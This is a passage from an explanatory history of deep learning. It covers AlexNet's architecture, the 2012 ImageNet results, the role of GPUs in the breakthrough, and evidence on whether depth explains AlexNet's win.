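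AlexNet had fewer learned weights than some of the hand-designed pipelines it beat, so a larger number of parameters cannot explain its win over them. Each linear classifier in these pipelines has one weight for every number used to describe an image, so Oxford's thousand classifiers had about 270 million weights, more than four times as many as AlexNet. A joint entry from the Xerox research centre in Grenoble and the French institute INRIA used about a million numbers per image, and so about a billion weights, and had an error of 27.1%. The same team's smaller version, with 64,000 numbers per image, had an error of 33.4%. The shallow method therefore also improved with size, but AlexNet easily beat the largest version with a fraction of the weights.

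### AlexNet's eight layers

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, reprinted 2017) describes a network that takes in the red, green and blue values of 224 by 224 pixels, 150,528 numbers in all. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The parameter counts below are calculated from the published filter sizes and include biases.

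| Layer | Type | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11, moving 4 pixels at a time | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 443,000 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 37.8 million |
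| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | Fully connected, output | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The network has about 61 million parameters, and the five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of them. Layer 6 alone holds 62%, because it connects 9,216 numbers to 4,096 neurons. But the convolutional layers do roughly nine tenths of the arithmetic. In the slides for their contest talk, Krizhevsky and colleagues counted 630 million connections, of which the fully connected layers account for about 59 million.

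After layers 1, 2 and 5, the network shrinks the feature maps by max pooling, which slides a 3 × 3 window over each map, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest value. After layers 1 and 2, the network also normalises each output by dividing it by an amount that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position. The output layer converts its 1,000 numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. For three outputs of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

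After training, the 96 filters in the network's first layer had become detectors for edges and stripes of various orientations and for coloured blobs, though nobody had programmed them to detect edges or colours. They were similar to what the designers of SIFT had built by hand, since SIFT also records the directions of brightness changes. In layer 7, the outputs for two photographs of elephants in different poses were often close together even when their pixels were very different, much as the hidden layer in the XOR example brought two distant inputs to the same point.

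AlexNet used several of the training methods that had made deeper networks practical by 2011. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the ReLU as its architecture's most important unusual feature. On small photographs, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh. They did no pretraining, although they expected it to help. They drew all starting weights with the same standard deviation, 0.01, instead of using Glorot and Bengio's formula, and set the biases in five of the eight layers to 1 so that the ReLUs would start with positive inputs.

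### Dropout and data augmentation

The group worried most about overfitting. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.28 million labels provide roughly 13 million bits to determine 60 million weights. Hinton's group had done the same calculation for handwritten digits in 2006 and had responded by modelling the images. For AlexNet, the group made training harder in two ways.

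One technique was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced only a few months earlier. Each time the network processes a training image, every neuron in layers 6 and 7 has a one-in-two chance of being switched off. A switched-off neuron outputs zero and takes no part in that step of backpropagation. A neuron therefore cannot rely on any particular other neuron being present, and has to learn features that are useful alongside many different sets of neurons.

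In testing, all the neurons are on, so the network halves their outputs to compensate. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, 2 and 4. During training, each input is missing half the time, so the sum is 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the average is 3. During testing, the sum is half of 2 + 4, which is also 3. Training with dropout resembles training a vast number of overlapping networks and averaging their predictions. It took about twice as many steps as training without dropout.

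The other was data augmentation, which means making new training examples by changing old ones without affecting the label. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 squares cut from it, half of them mirrored. By their count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048 (32 horizontal positions × 32 vertical positions × 2), though the copies are very similar to each other. They also shifted the colours slightly at random to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the error on the first guess by over one percentage point.

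Cropping also helped in testing. The network classified five crops of each test image, taken from the four corners and the centre, along with their mirror images, and averaged the ten predictions. On the 2010 contest's images, this lowered the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the network overfitted substantially without the cropping or without dropout, but they give no error rates for those versions. They found that two smaller features, normalisation and overlapping pooling windows, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 and 0.3 points respectively. They also removed single layers, and concluded from the resulting drops in accuracy that depth was important.

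### The scores

The Toronto team, which called itself SuperVision, submitted two sets of predictions for labelling the photographs. The table shows the scores for both, along with those of single networks and the rival teams.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained on the full ImageNet | 15.3% |
| AlexNet, five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra convolutional layer, pretrained on the full ImageNet | 16.6% |
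| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| University of Tokyo (ISI), runner-up | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The two single-network figures come from the validation images, since the test labels were secret. The group found that error rates on the validation and test sets were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

People usually compare the winning entry's error of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, a gap of 10.9 points. But two of the networks in the winning entry were pretrained on the full ImageNet release, 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, while the runner-up used only the contest's images. Toronto's second entry, which the official page lists as using only the supplied data, had an error of 16.4%, a gap of 9.8 points. A single network leads by 8.0 points, although this comparison is a little unfair to it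 because the runner-up, from Tokyo, also combined several classifiers. The 8-point lead on equal data is the better measure of what AlexNet added, and it is still large compared with the drop in the winning error between 2010 and 2011, which was only 2.4 points, from 28.2% to 25.8%.

The gap between AlexNet and the runner-up, the Tokyo entry, was too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each error rate would vary with a different sample of images. Their 99.9% ranges are 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's five networks and 25.7% to 26.7% for the Tokyo entry. The organisers also found that AlexNet beat the Tokyo entry on nearly every category. Some objects remained hard for all the entries. The average error was 88% for ladles, compared with 0.2% for geysers.

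However, the contest did not isolate the effect of depth. All the serious rivals in 2012 used hand-designed descriptors, and no team entered a neural network with one hidden layer, or a convolutional network with three or four. AlexNet differed from the runner-up in learning its features, using convolution and having eight layers. The pretrained network with an extra layer reduced the error rate from 18.2% to 16.6%, but that improvement could have come from the layer or from the additional images.

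### AlexNet and LeNet

AlexNet resembles LeNet-5, LeCun's 1998 network for reading digits, more closely than it resembles any other entry in the 2012 contest. LeCun counted seven layers in LeNet-5, but two of those mainly shrink the feature maps. LeNet-5 has five layers by the count used for AlexNet, which includes only convolutional and fully connected layers.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
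|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.28 million | 21 |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 150,528 | 192 |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Depth changed far less than anything else in the table. It may not have mattered least, because one more layer can do more for a network than one more image. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that people discovered depth in 2012. In the prologue they added in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more computation and labelled data.

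The contest's results came out at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence in October 2012. A computer vision researcher described the session in an interview for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). According to the researcher, Li asked LeCun whether the models were really so different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he answered, "Nope, they're exactly the same and we won all the competitions with them!"

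This claim is not literally true. LeCun's networks of the 1980s had no ReLUs and no dropout, and the one that read zip codes had only 9,760 parameters. But the claim fairly describes the basic design, in which convolutional layers feed fully connected layers and backpropagation trains them all on labelled examples. LeCun had a motive to stress the continuity, since he had developed that design.

### The meeting in Florence

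The witness, who spoke anonymously in 2018, got some details wrong, giving the runners-up's error rates as 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68% when the official figures were 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, and AlexNet's size as 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. The account is better evidence of the mood of the session than of exactly who said what.

Krizhevsky spoke last, after the Oxford and Tokyo teams had presented their Fisher vector methods. The witness remembered a packed room and a young speaker who knew almost nothing about computer vision. Leading researchers objected that the method could not work. Someone asked a standard question in the field, whether the model's answers would stay the same if the image moved, and according to the witness Krizhevsky did not understand it. LeCun stood up at the back and answered for him.

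Others remembered LeCun's comments differently. According to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI, LeCun called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". The two accounts are compatible, since an old design can mark a turning point when it finally works on a hard problem.

Pride was only part of the objection. According to the witness, these researchers believed that you had to be able to explain why each part of a system was there. A Fisher vector pipeline meets that standard because its designers chose every step for a reason, but a network with 60 million learned weights does not. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their 2017 prologue that, around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

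Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes a researcher who, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because the students feared that reviewers would reject their papers.

The contest did not answer the reviewers' reasonable objection, because a low error rate does not show how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues reply that careful design by hand does not scale, and that with enough data and computation, learning beats programming on tasks that require combining many noisy cues. The 2012 scores support this for photographs, but they do not explain why learning works, which is what the reviewers wanted to know.

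The organisers also seemed unsure what they had seen. In the closing slides of *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) listed convolutional neural networks as the year's promising technique, after similar entries for the winning methods of 2010 and 2011. On the next slide, they asked whether there should be a contest in 2013.

### From one network to nearly all of them

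In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. At least nine teams beat the 16.4% error that AlexNet had scored on the supplied data. The winner, the company Clarifai, had an error of 11.7%.

In 2014, 36 teams took part, and almost all of them used convolutional networks. Google's GoogLeNet won with an error rate of 6.7%. Oxford came second with 7.3%, using networks of up to 19 layers. In 2012, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of the same Oxford group had entered the Fisher vector pipeline, which had an error rate of 27.0%.

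In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the 2012 paper had "precipitated the rapid adoption of deep learning" in computer vision. The lists of entries are consistent with that, though two of the three were not neutral. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winners' error fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest.

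### Did the benchmark favour deep networks?

Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won four image recognition contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but most of the field took little notice. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history for the Computer History Museum, attributes this to the small datasets in those contests.

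Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that winning a contest cannot by itself justify a whole field in changing its methods, because someone first has to decide which contests count. ImageNet differed from earlier contests mainly in its size. Deep networks gain more from additional data and computation than other methods do, while support vector machines and similar methods can often do better on small datasets. Dotan and Milli therefore say that judging methods by their accuracy on ImageNet tests them under the conditions that suit deep networks best. Accuracy also leaves out the energy that training uses and the privacy of the people whose data a company collects.

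The choice of neural networks reportedly reinforced itself, as companies then built chips and software specifically for them. Before 2012, the computation used for leading systems doubled about every two years. Afterwards it doubled every three or four months.

Nobody rigged the contest in favor of neural networks. Li was not thinking about them when she built ImageNet, and support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. After the second contest, she wondered whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms. The other teams in 2012 had the same images and could use as much computation as they liked. Regardless of anyone's intentions, Dotan and Milli's argument depends on whether accuracy, with no limit on data or computation, is the right way to compare methods. The contest results cannot settle that.

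Trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, Hinton's pretrained deep network made 15 fewer errors per 10,000 images than the support vector machine. Trained on 1.28 million photographs, a single AlexNet made 8 fewer errors per 100 images than the best hand-designed system. The advantage of deep networks seems to depend heavily on the size and difficulty of the problem, which fits the view that a lack of data had held them back. The comparison is loose, though, because digits leave little room for improvement and Hinton's network did not use convolution.

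More data explains only part of the improvement after 2012. The contest also had a task in which programs had to find and name every object in a picture, scored from 0 to 100. The best score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, while the number of training images for the task grew by only about 15%. Russakovsky and colleagues reran the same programs on the old and new data and found that the extra images, or images borrowed from the labelling task, each raised scores by about 1 to 4 points. They attributed most of the remaining rise to better methods. Their comparison does not show the effect of a twentyfold increase in data, which is closer to the difference between LeNet's training set and AlexNet's.

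### The dispute over credit

The 2015 review in *Nature* started an argument over credit. Schmidhuber complained in an open letter that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton mostly cited one another and left out the people who had done the work first. He named Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in the 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the method behind backpropagation in 1970. He also pointed to his own group's contest wins. The review described convolutional networks as largely forsaken until the 2012 ImageNet contest, but Cireşan's victories came earlier. A message on a mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2015) said that many people in computer vision were furious about the review and probably had some valid points.

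The dates support Schmidhuber. When Krizhevsky and colleagues reprinted their paper in 2017, they cited Linnainmaa's work and Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis for backpropagation in a new prologue, and wrote in the epilogue that much of the credit should go to the pioneers who spent years developing convolutional networks. But they called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", because it was finally large enough to show what neural networks could do.

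The usual answer about Cireşan's wins is that his networks were deep and convolutional and ran on graphics processors, but the datasets were too small to convince people who worked on ordinary photographs. The choice between Schmidhuber and Toronto depends on whether one gives credit for inventing a method or for showing that it works on a hard problem. Neither side claims that anyone invented deep networks in 2012. Hinton told Hsu that Sutskever had the idea of entering, Krizhevsky got the network to work, and he himself got the Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared in 2024.

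## What did graphics processors contribute?

According to Hsu, Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer with two graphics cards. A full training run took five to six days and would probably have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor. More computation is one of the rival explanations for the records after 2012, but its effect is hard to separate from that of depth because every extra layer adds computation.

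### Why a layer suits a graphics card

Nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, which multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running total. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another's results, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can compute all of them at once. It can also process many of AlexNet's training images at once, because the weights change only after each batch of 128.

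Convolution has the same structure, though this is less obvious. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard turned it into a multiplication of two tables of numbers in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). In the small image from the first section, with pixel values 0 to 8, each 2-by-2 patch becomes a row. The computer then multiplies every row by the same filter, with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3.

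| Patch | Patch written as a row | Row times filter (0, 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 19 |
| Top right | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 25 |
| Bottom left | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 37 |
| Bottom right | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 43 |

A second filter just adds another column of results. The central pixel appears in all four rows, so the method uses more memory, but the programmer can do the whole computation with an existing, highly tuned routine for multiplying matrices.

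An ordinary processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work. It has a few cores and uses much of its chip for caches (small, fast memories) and for control circuits that let it run any sequence of instructions quickly. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes this mismatch to the narrow channel between processor and memory, through which all the weights and inputs have to pass. Even the MNIST digits, at almost 50 megabytes, were too big for the cache of any processor sold in 2010.

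A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does. The Nvidia GTX 280, which several of the early experiments used, had 240 cores and could keep thousands of small tasks going at once. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) describe the main drawback, the slow transfer of data between the computer's memory and the card's. To limit these transfers, they kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent the training examples over in large chunks.

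Many ordinary computers could not easily replace a GPU. Each update to the weights depends on the previous one, so a programmer can't simply divide the training images among a hundred machines and combine the results at the end. A GPU does its parallel work within each update. But it still has to compute the layers in order, so the speedup is greatest when each layer is large. Hardware considerations alone would therefore have favoured wide networks over deep ones.

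### Programming a card before and after CUDA

GPUs were built to draw video games, and until 2007 programmers who wanted to use them for anything else had to express their calculations as graphics operations. A few people did this for neural networks. In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006) made a two-layer network run a little over three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They ruled out support vector machines and decision trees because those methods fetch too much data from memory.

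Chellapilla and colleagues ran convolutional networks that read characters 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a graphics processor. However, their matrix method alone made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU, so the graphics processor was only about a third faster than the optimized CPU version. Speed-ups from this period depend a lot on how well researchers had optimized the CPU version.

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C that gave programmers direct access to the card's cores. The reported gains soon became much larger. Krizhevsky (2009) found no usable convolution code, so he wrote his own for *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. Convolution took 90% of his small network's training time, and it ran 125 to 150 times faster on the card than on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with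 Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) also reported a roughly hundredfold speedup.

Krizhevsky's network had a single convolutional layer of 64 filters and learned to sort 60,000 small colour photographs into ten categories. Training took about 20 minutes, and the network then classified 58% of its test images correctly. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons got about 50%, and since both networks had one hidden layer, depth does not explain the difference.

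Raina and colleagues estimated the speed-up more cautiously, because they compared the graphics card with a dual-core processor running a highly optimised matrix library. The card was 12 times faster for their smallest restricted Boltzmann machines and 72 times faster for the largest. Training one with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the CPU. They also cut training from several weeks to about a day for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in Hinton's pretrained digit network of 2006.

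### Cireşan's networks

Dan Cireşan's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA used the speed of graphics processors to test whether plain backpropagation failed in deep networks or just needed more time, which earlier researchers lacked the computing power to do. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained five fully connected networks on MNIST with "good old on-line back-propagation" and no pretraining. A GTX 280 ran the training about 40 times faster than a CPU.

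| Hidden layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 and 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 1,500 down to 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 2,000 down to 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 2,500 down to 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 1,000 each | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records, set by more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%. Training the network at a fortieth of the speed would have taken about six months.

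Cireşan and colleagues concluded that both more layers and more neurons help. The table supports increasing both together but can't separate their effects, since the first four networks gain layers and neurons at the same time. Only the network with nine hidden layers breaks this pattern. It had more weights than the network with four hidden layers but made three more mistakes. That difference is too small to mean much, but it is hardly evidence that depth caused the improvement.

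The experiment does show that long training can do much to overcome the vanishing gradient. The group also had some luck with its starting weights, which it drew uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. With layers of 1,000 neurons and the group's scaled tanh, each layer multiplies the variance of a small signal by about 1.1, close to the value of 1 that Glorot and Bengio recommended the same year. With much smaller starting weights, training a network with nine hidden layers might well have stalled, however fast the card was.

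Computation also made up for limited training data. Before every pass through the 60,000 training images, the program stretched, rotated and warped them slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. A network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons had an error of 1.53% on MNIST when trained on the original images. In 2003, Patrice Simard's group reached 0.70% with a network of the same size trained on distorted images. Cireşan's deeper and larger networks then halved that error.

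In 2011 Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved on to convolutional networks in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Training now took days instead of months, so they could compare many designs. On MNIST, a network with two convolutional hidden layers had an error of 1.02%, and adding a fully connected layer cut that to 0.55%. A third convolutional layer cut it to 0.38%, and a network with seven hidden layers reached 0.35%. The deeper networks also learned in fewer passes through the training data. After three passes, the network with seven hidden layers had an error of 0.97%, and one with four had 1.58%. This is better evidence for depth than the 2010 table, although the deeper networks were again larger.

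Wider layers also helped. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the group kept the number of layers fixed and raised the number of feature maps per layer from 100 to 400. The error fell until it reached 19.51% at 300 maps, below the previous best of 20.40%.

The group's networks then won four contests in a row, on the dates listed in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021):

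- 15 May 2011: recognising handwritten Chinese characters
- 6 August 2011: recognising traffic signs
- 1 March 2012: tracing the membranes of neurons in electron microscope images
- 10 September 2012: finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue

Three of the four contests had far fewer training images than ImageNet's 1.28 million. With a fast graphics processor, these networks could already beat other methods on narrow tasks without a dataset the size of ImageNet.

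### The arithmetic of AlexNet

The number of multiply-adds in a convolutional layer is the number of outputs times the number of weights that feed each output. In layer 3 of AlexNet, each of the 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 outputs is a sum of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 products, so the layer takes about 150 million multiply-adds per image. The other counts in the table come from the same calculation, using the published layer sizes.

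| Layer | Outputs | Weights per output | Multiply-adds (millions) | Share of computation | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 224 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 150 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 75 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 38 | 5% | 62% |
| 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 | 2% | 28% |
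| 8 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4 | 1% | 7% |

The total is about 724 million multiply-adds, somewhat more than the 630 million connections on the group's slides. The convolutional layers account for 92% of the computation and about 4% of the weights.

Because of this imbalance, the effect of adding a layer depends on its type. A second copy of layer 4, which is convolutional, would add about 1% to the weights and 15% to the computation. Its outputs for a whole batch of images would take up only about 33 megabytes of the card's 3 gigabytes of memory. A second copy of layer 7, which is fully connected, would add 28% to the weights and only 2% to the computation. So anyone who wanted a deeper convolutional network in 2012 mainly needed faster arithmetic. A wider network needed it too, since doubling the feature maps in every convolutional layer roughly quadruples the work.

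A training step takes about three times as many multiply-adds as a forward pass, because the error signals and the gradients each require roughly as many as the outputs. That makes about 2.2 billion multiply-adds per image. The network trained on 1.2 million images 90 times each, or 108 million images in all, which took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds.

Over five and a half days, this works out to about 490 billion multiply-adds a second, or 4.4 milliseconds per image. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), from Cireşan's institute, reports that a GPU was more than 50 times faster than a standard processor. At that ratio, one standard processor would have needed about a year and a half to do the work of the two cards.

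Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. Each run took five to six days, so a year allowed time for around 65 full runs. On an ordinary processor, he would not have finished even one in that time. Making so many runs possible may be the most important thing graphics processors contributed, because nobody knew in advance which combination of layers, dropout and starting weights would work.

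The cards still limited the design. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network split across two cards because it was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Each card held half of the filters, and to save time the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. The filters in layer 2, for instance, take input only from the 48 of 96 feature maps that are on their own card, so each filter has 1,200 weights instead of 2,400.

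The split also provided a small test of width. The group compared the two-card network with a one-card version that had half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers but about the same total number of weights. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower, and it trained slightly faster. Both networks had eight layers, so the extra computation improved accuracy through width alone.

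### Google's 16,000 cores

In the same year, Google took the other route to more computation by connecting many ordinary processors. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images from the internet, to see whether it could learn to detect faces without being told which images contained one. Training ran for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. Each update depends on the last, and the machines got around this by sending in their weight changes without waiting for one another.

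A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. This took about 6 machine-days, compared with Google's 3,000. The machines differed, so the 500-fold ratio overstates the difference between the chips.

GPUs were not strictly necessary in 2012, since a company with a data centre could train a network with a billion connections without them. But Krizhevsky and many of the others with the time and inclination to try neural networks were graduate students, who usually did not have that much hardware.

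### Could the breakthrough have come earlier?

Since backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the late 1980s, faster chips might have brought the breakthrough sooner.

Hooker thinks deep networks would have succeeded earlier with suitable hardware. They are her main example of what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. In the 1980s and 1990s, ordinary processors improved so quickly that a specialised chip could be obsolete before it paid for itself. The specialised machines that were built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were mostly designed for the logic programming then popular in AI. Neural network chips existed but had no mass market to pay for their development, whereas GPUs had one in video games.

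Hooker goes too far when she writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". LeNet-5 had five layers and was reading cheques in the 1990s, and Hinton's group trained its deep digit network on an ordinary processor in about a week. A network of AlexNet's size, however, was not feasible on CPUs. Hooker also admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

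A 2026 post, MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, attempts a version of that calculation. It assumes that training a current language model takes about 10²⁶ operations and estimates the cost on the best computer of each period. The estimate is about $9 billion trillion in today's money on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and $105 million on rented chips in 2026. By these totals, the cost fell by a factor of about 700 billion between 1946 and 2012 (the post gives 719 trillion, apparently a slip) and by a factor of only 114 since. MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency limited AI for most of its history more than willingness to spend did.

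Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations if each multiply-add counts as two. At the same rates, that would have cost around $40 trillion in 1946 and less than $60 on Titan. The cost would have ruled out training it in the 1940s, but backpropagation didn't exist then either. The years just before 2012 are more useful for judging how much computing cost mattered.

Cireşan's group estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade. If so, training AlexNet on a machine of the same price would have taken between one and a half and fifteen years in 2002, and between two and six months in 2007. This extrapolation is crude because it ignores memory, and the 3 gigabytes on each card were a constraint. Nobody could have trained something like AlexNet in the early 1990s, but the estimate suggests that a patient group with a modest budget could have done so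 around 2007 or 2008, and a rich laboratory perhaps a few years earlier.

In 2007, however, Li's group was still collecting and labelling ImageNet. The ReLU and dropout also came later. The ReLU's sixfold speed-up over tanh equals two and a half to four years of hardware progress at Cireşan's rate. The Toronto group wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks without the ReLU.

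MIT FutureTech replies that ideas and data are "downstream" of computation. With more computation, better results would have shown researchers sooner which ideas were worth pursuing, and would have attracted people and money. Large collections of images and text also depend on the internet and cheap computers. This argument is plausible for ideas, since the ReLU is a very simple function whose advantage becomes obvious only when someone trains large networks on many labelled examples. It is less convincing for ImageNet, which needed the web but also needed Li to decide, against the advice of colleagues, that such a collection was worth making. The argument is also hard to test, because one can claim that almost any missing ingredient would have appeared earlier if computers had been faster.

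*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects to the idea of a hardware lottery because researchers can influence hardware and can write algorithms for machines that are not yet common. The programmers who wrote neural networks as graphics operations before 2007 did something close to that, and Krizhevsky wrote his convolution code two years after CUDA appeared. Hardware also influenced network design. In his 2009 network, Krizhevsky cut each filter's output from 33 by 33 to 32 by 32 because GPUs handle that size better.

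Hardware can't explain why deep networks didn't win the ImageNet contest in 2011. By the middle of that year, Cireşan's group had published fast GPU networks and won its first contest, the GTX 580 was on sale, and anyone could enter the ImageNet contest, but support vector machines won it. According to Hsu, Sutskever didn't convince Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet until 2011.

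## Was it depth that won on ImageNet?

Krizhevsky and colleagues based their case for depth on the finding that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made the network worse. Removing one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error (the share of images on which the network's first guess is wrong) by about two percentage points. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports how much other parts of the system reduced top-1 error.

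| Part of the system | Reduction in top-1 error (points) |
|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 2.6 |
| One middle convolutional layer | about 2 |
| More filters per layer, spread over two cards | 1.7 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image | 1.5 |
| Normalising the outputs of neighbouring filters | 1.4 |
| Shifting the colours of the training images | over 1 |
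| Overlapping pooling windows | 0.4 |

Adding a layer reduced error about as much as each of the other ideas in the system did, and averaging five networks, which adds no depth, reduced it more. On the 2010 contest's images, AlexNet's top-1 error was 8.2 points lower than the best Fisher vector method's, so no single item in the table comes close to explaining the win.

Removing a layer changes more than the depth. Layer 4 holds about 1% of AlexNet's weights but does 15% of its computation. Taking it out also shrinks the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given output. Going by the published filter sizes, an output of layer 5 depends on a square 163 pixels wide with layer 4 and 131 without it. Krizhevsky had also spent a year tuning the eight-layer network, and the seven-layer versions were probably tuned much less. The two-point drop in accuracy may therefore overstate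 what depth itself contributed.

### Removing several layers at once

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) rebuilt AlexNet, came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error, and then trained versions with fewer layers from scratch.

| Layers removed | Layers left | Top-1 error, training | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
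| None | 8 | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |

When Zeiler and Fergus removed layer 7 of AlexNet, which holds more than a quarter of the weights, the network did about as well as before. Removing layers 3 and 4, which hold less than 3% of the weights, added 4 points to the top-5 error, and removing layers 6 and 7 added 4.3 points. Removing all four layers added 32 points, far more than the two increases combined. They concluded that the network needs a minimum depth more than it needs any particular layer.

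That conclusion is plausible, but the four-layer network is weak evidence for it. It had about 10 million weights, a sixth as many as AlexNet, and it misclassified 71% of its training images. Its top-5 error was nearly twice that of the Fisher vector systems of 2012, which had no hidden layers. It was probably too small or badly trained. A wider four-layer network would have been a fairer test, but Zeiler and Fergus did not report one.

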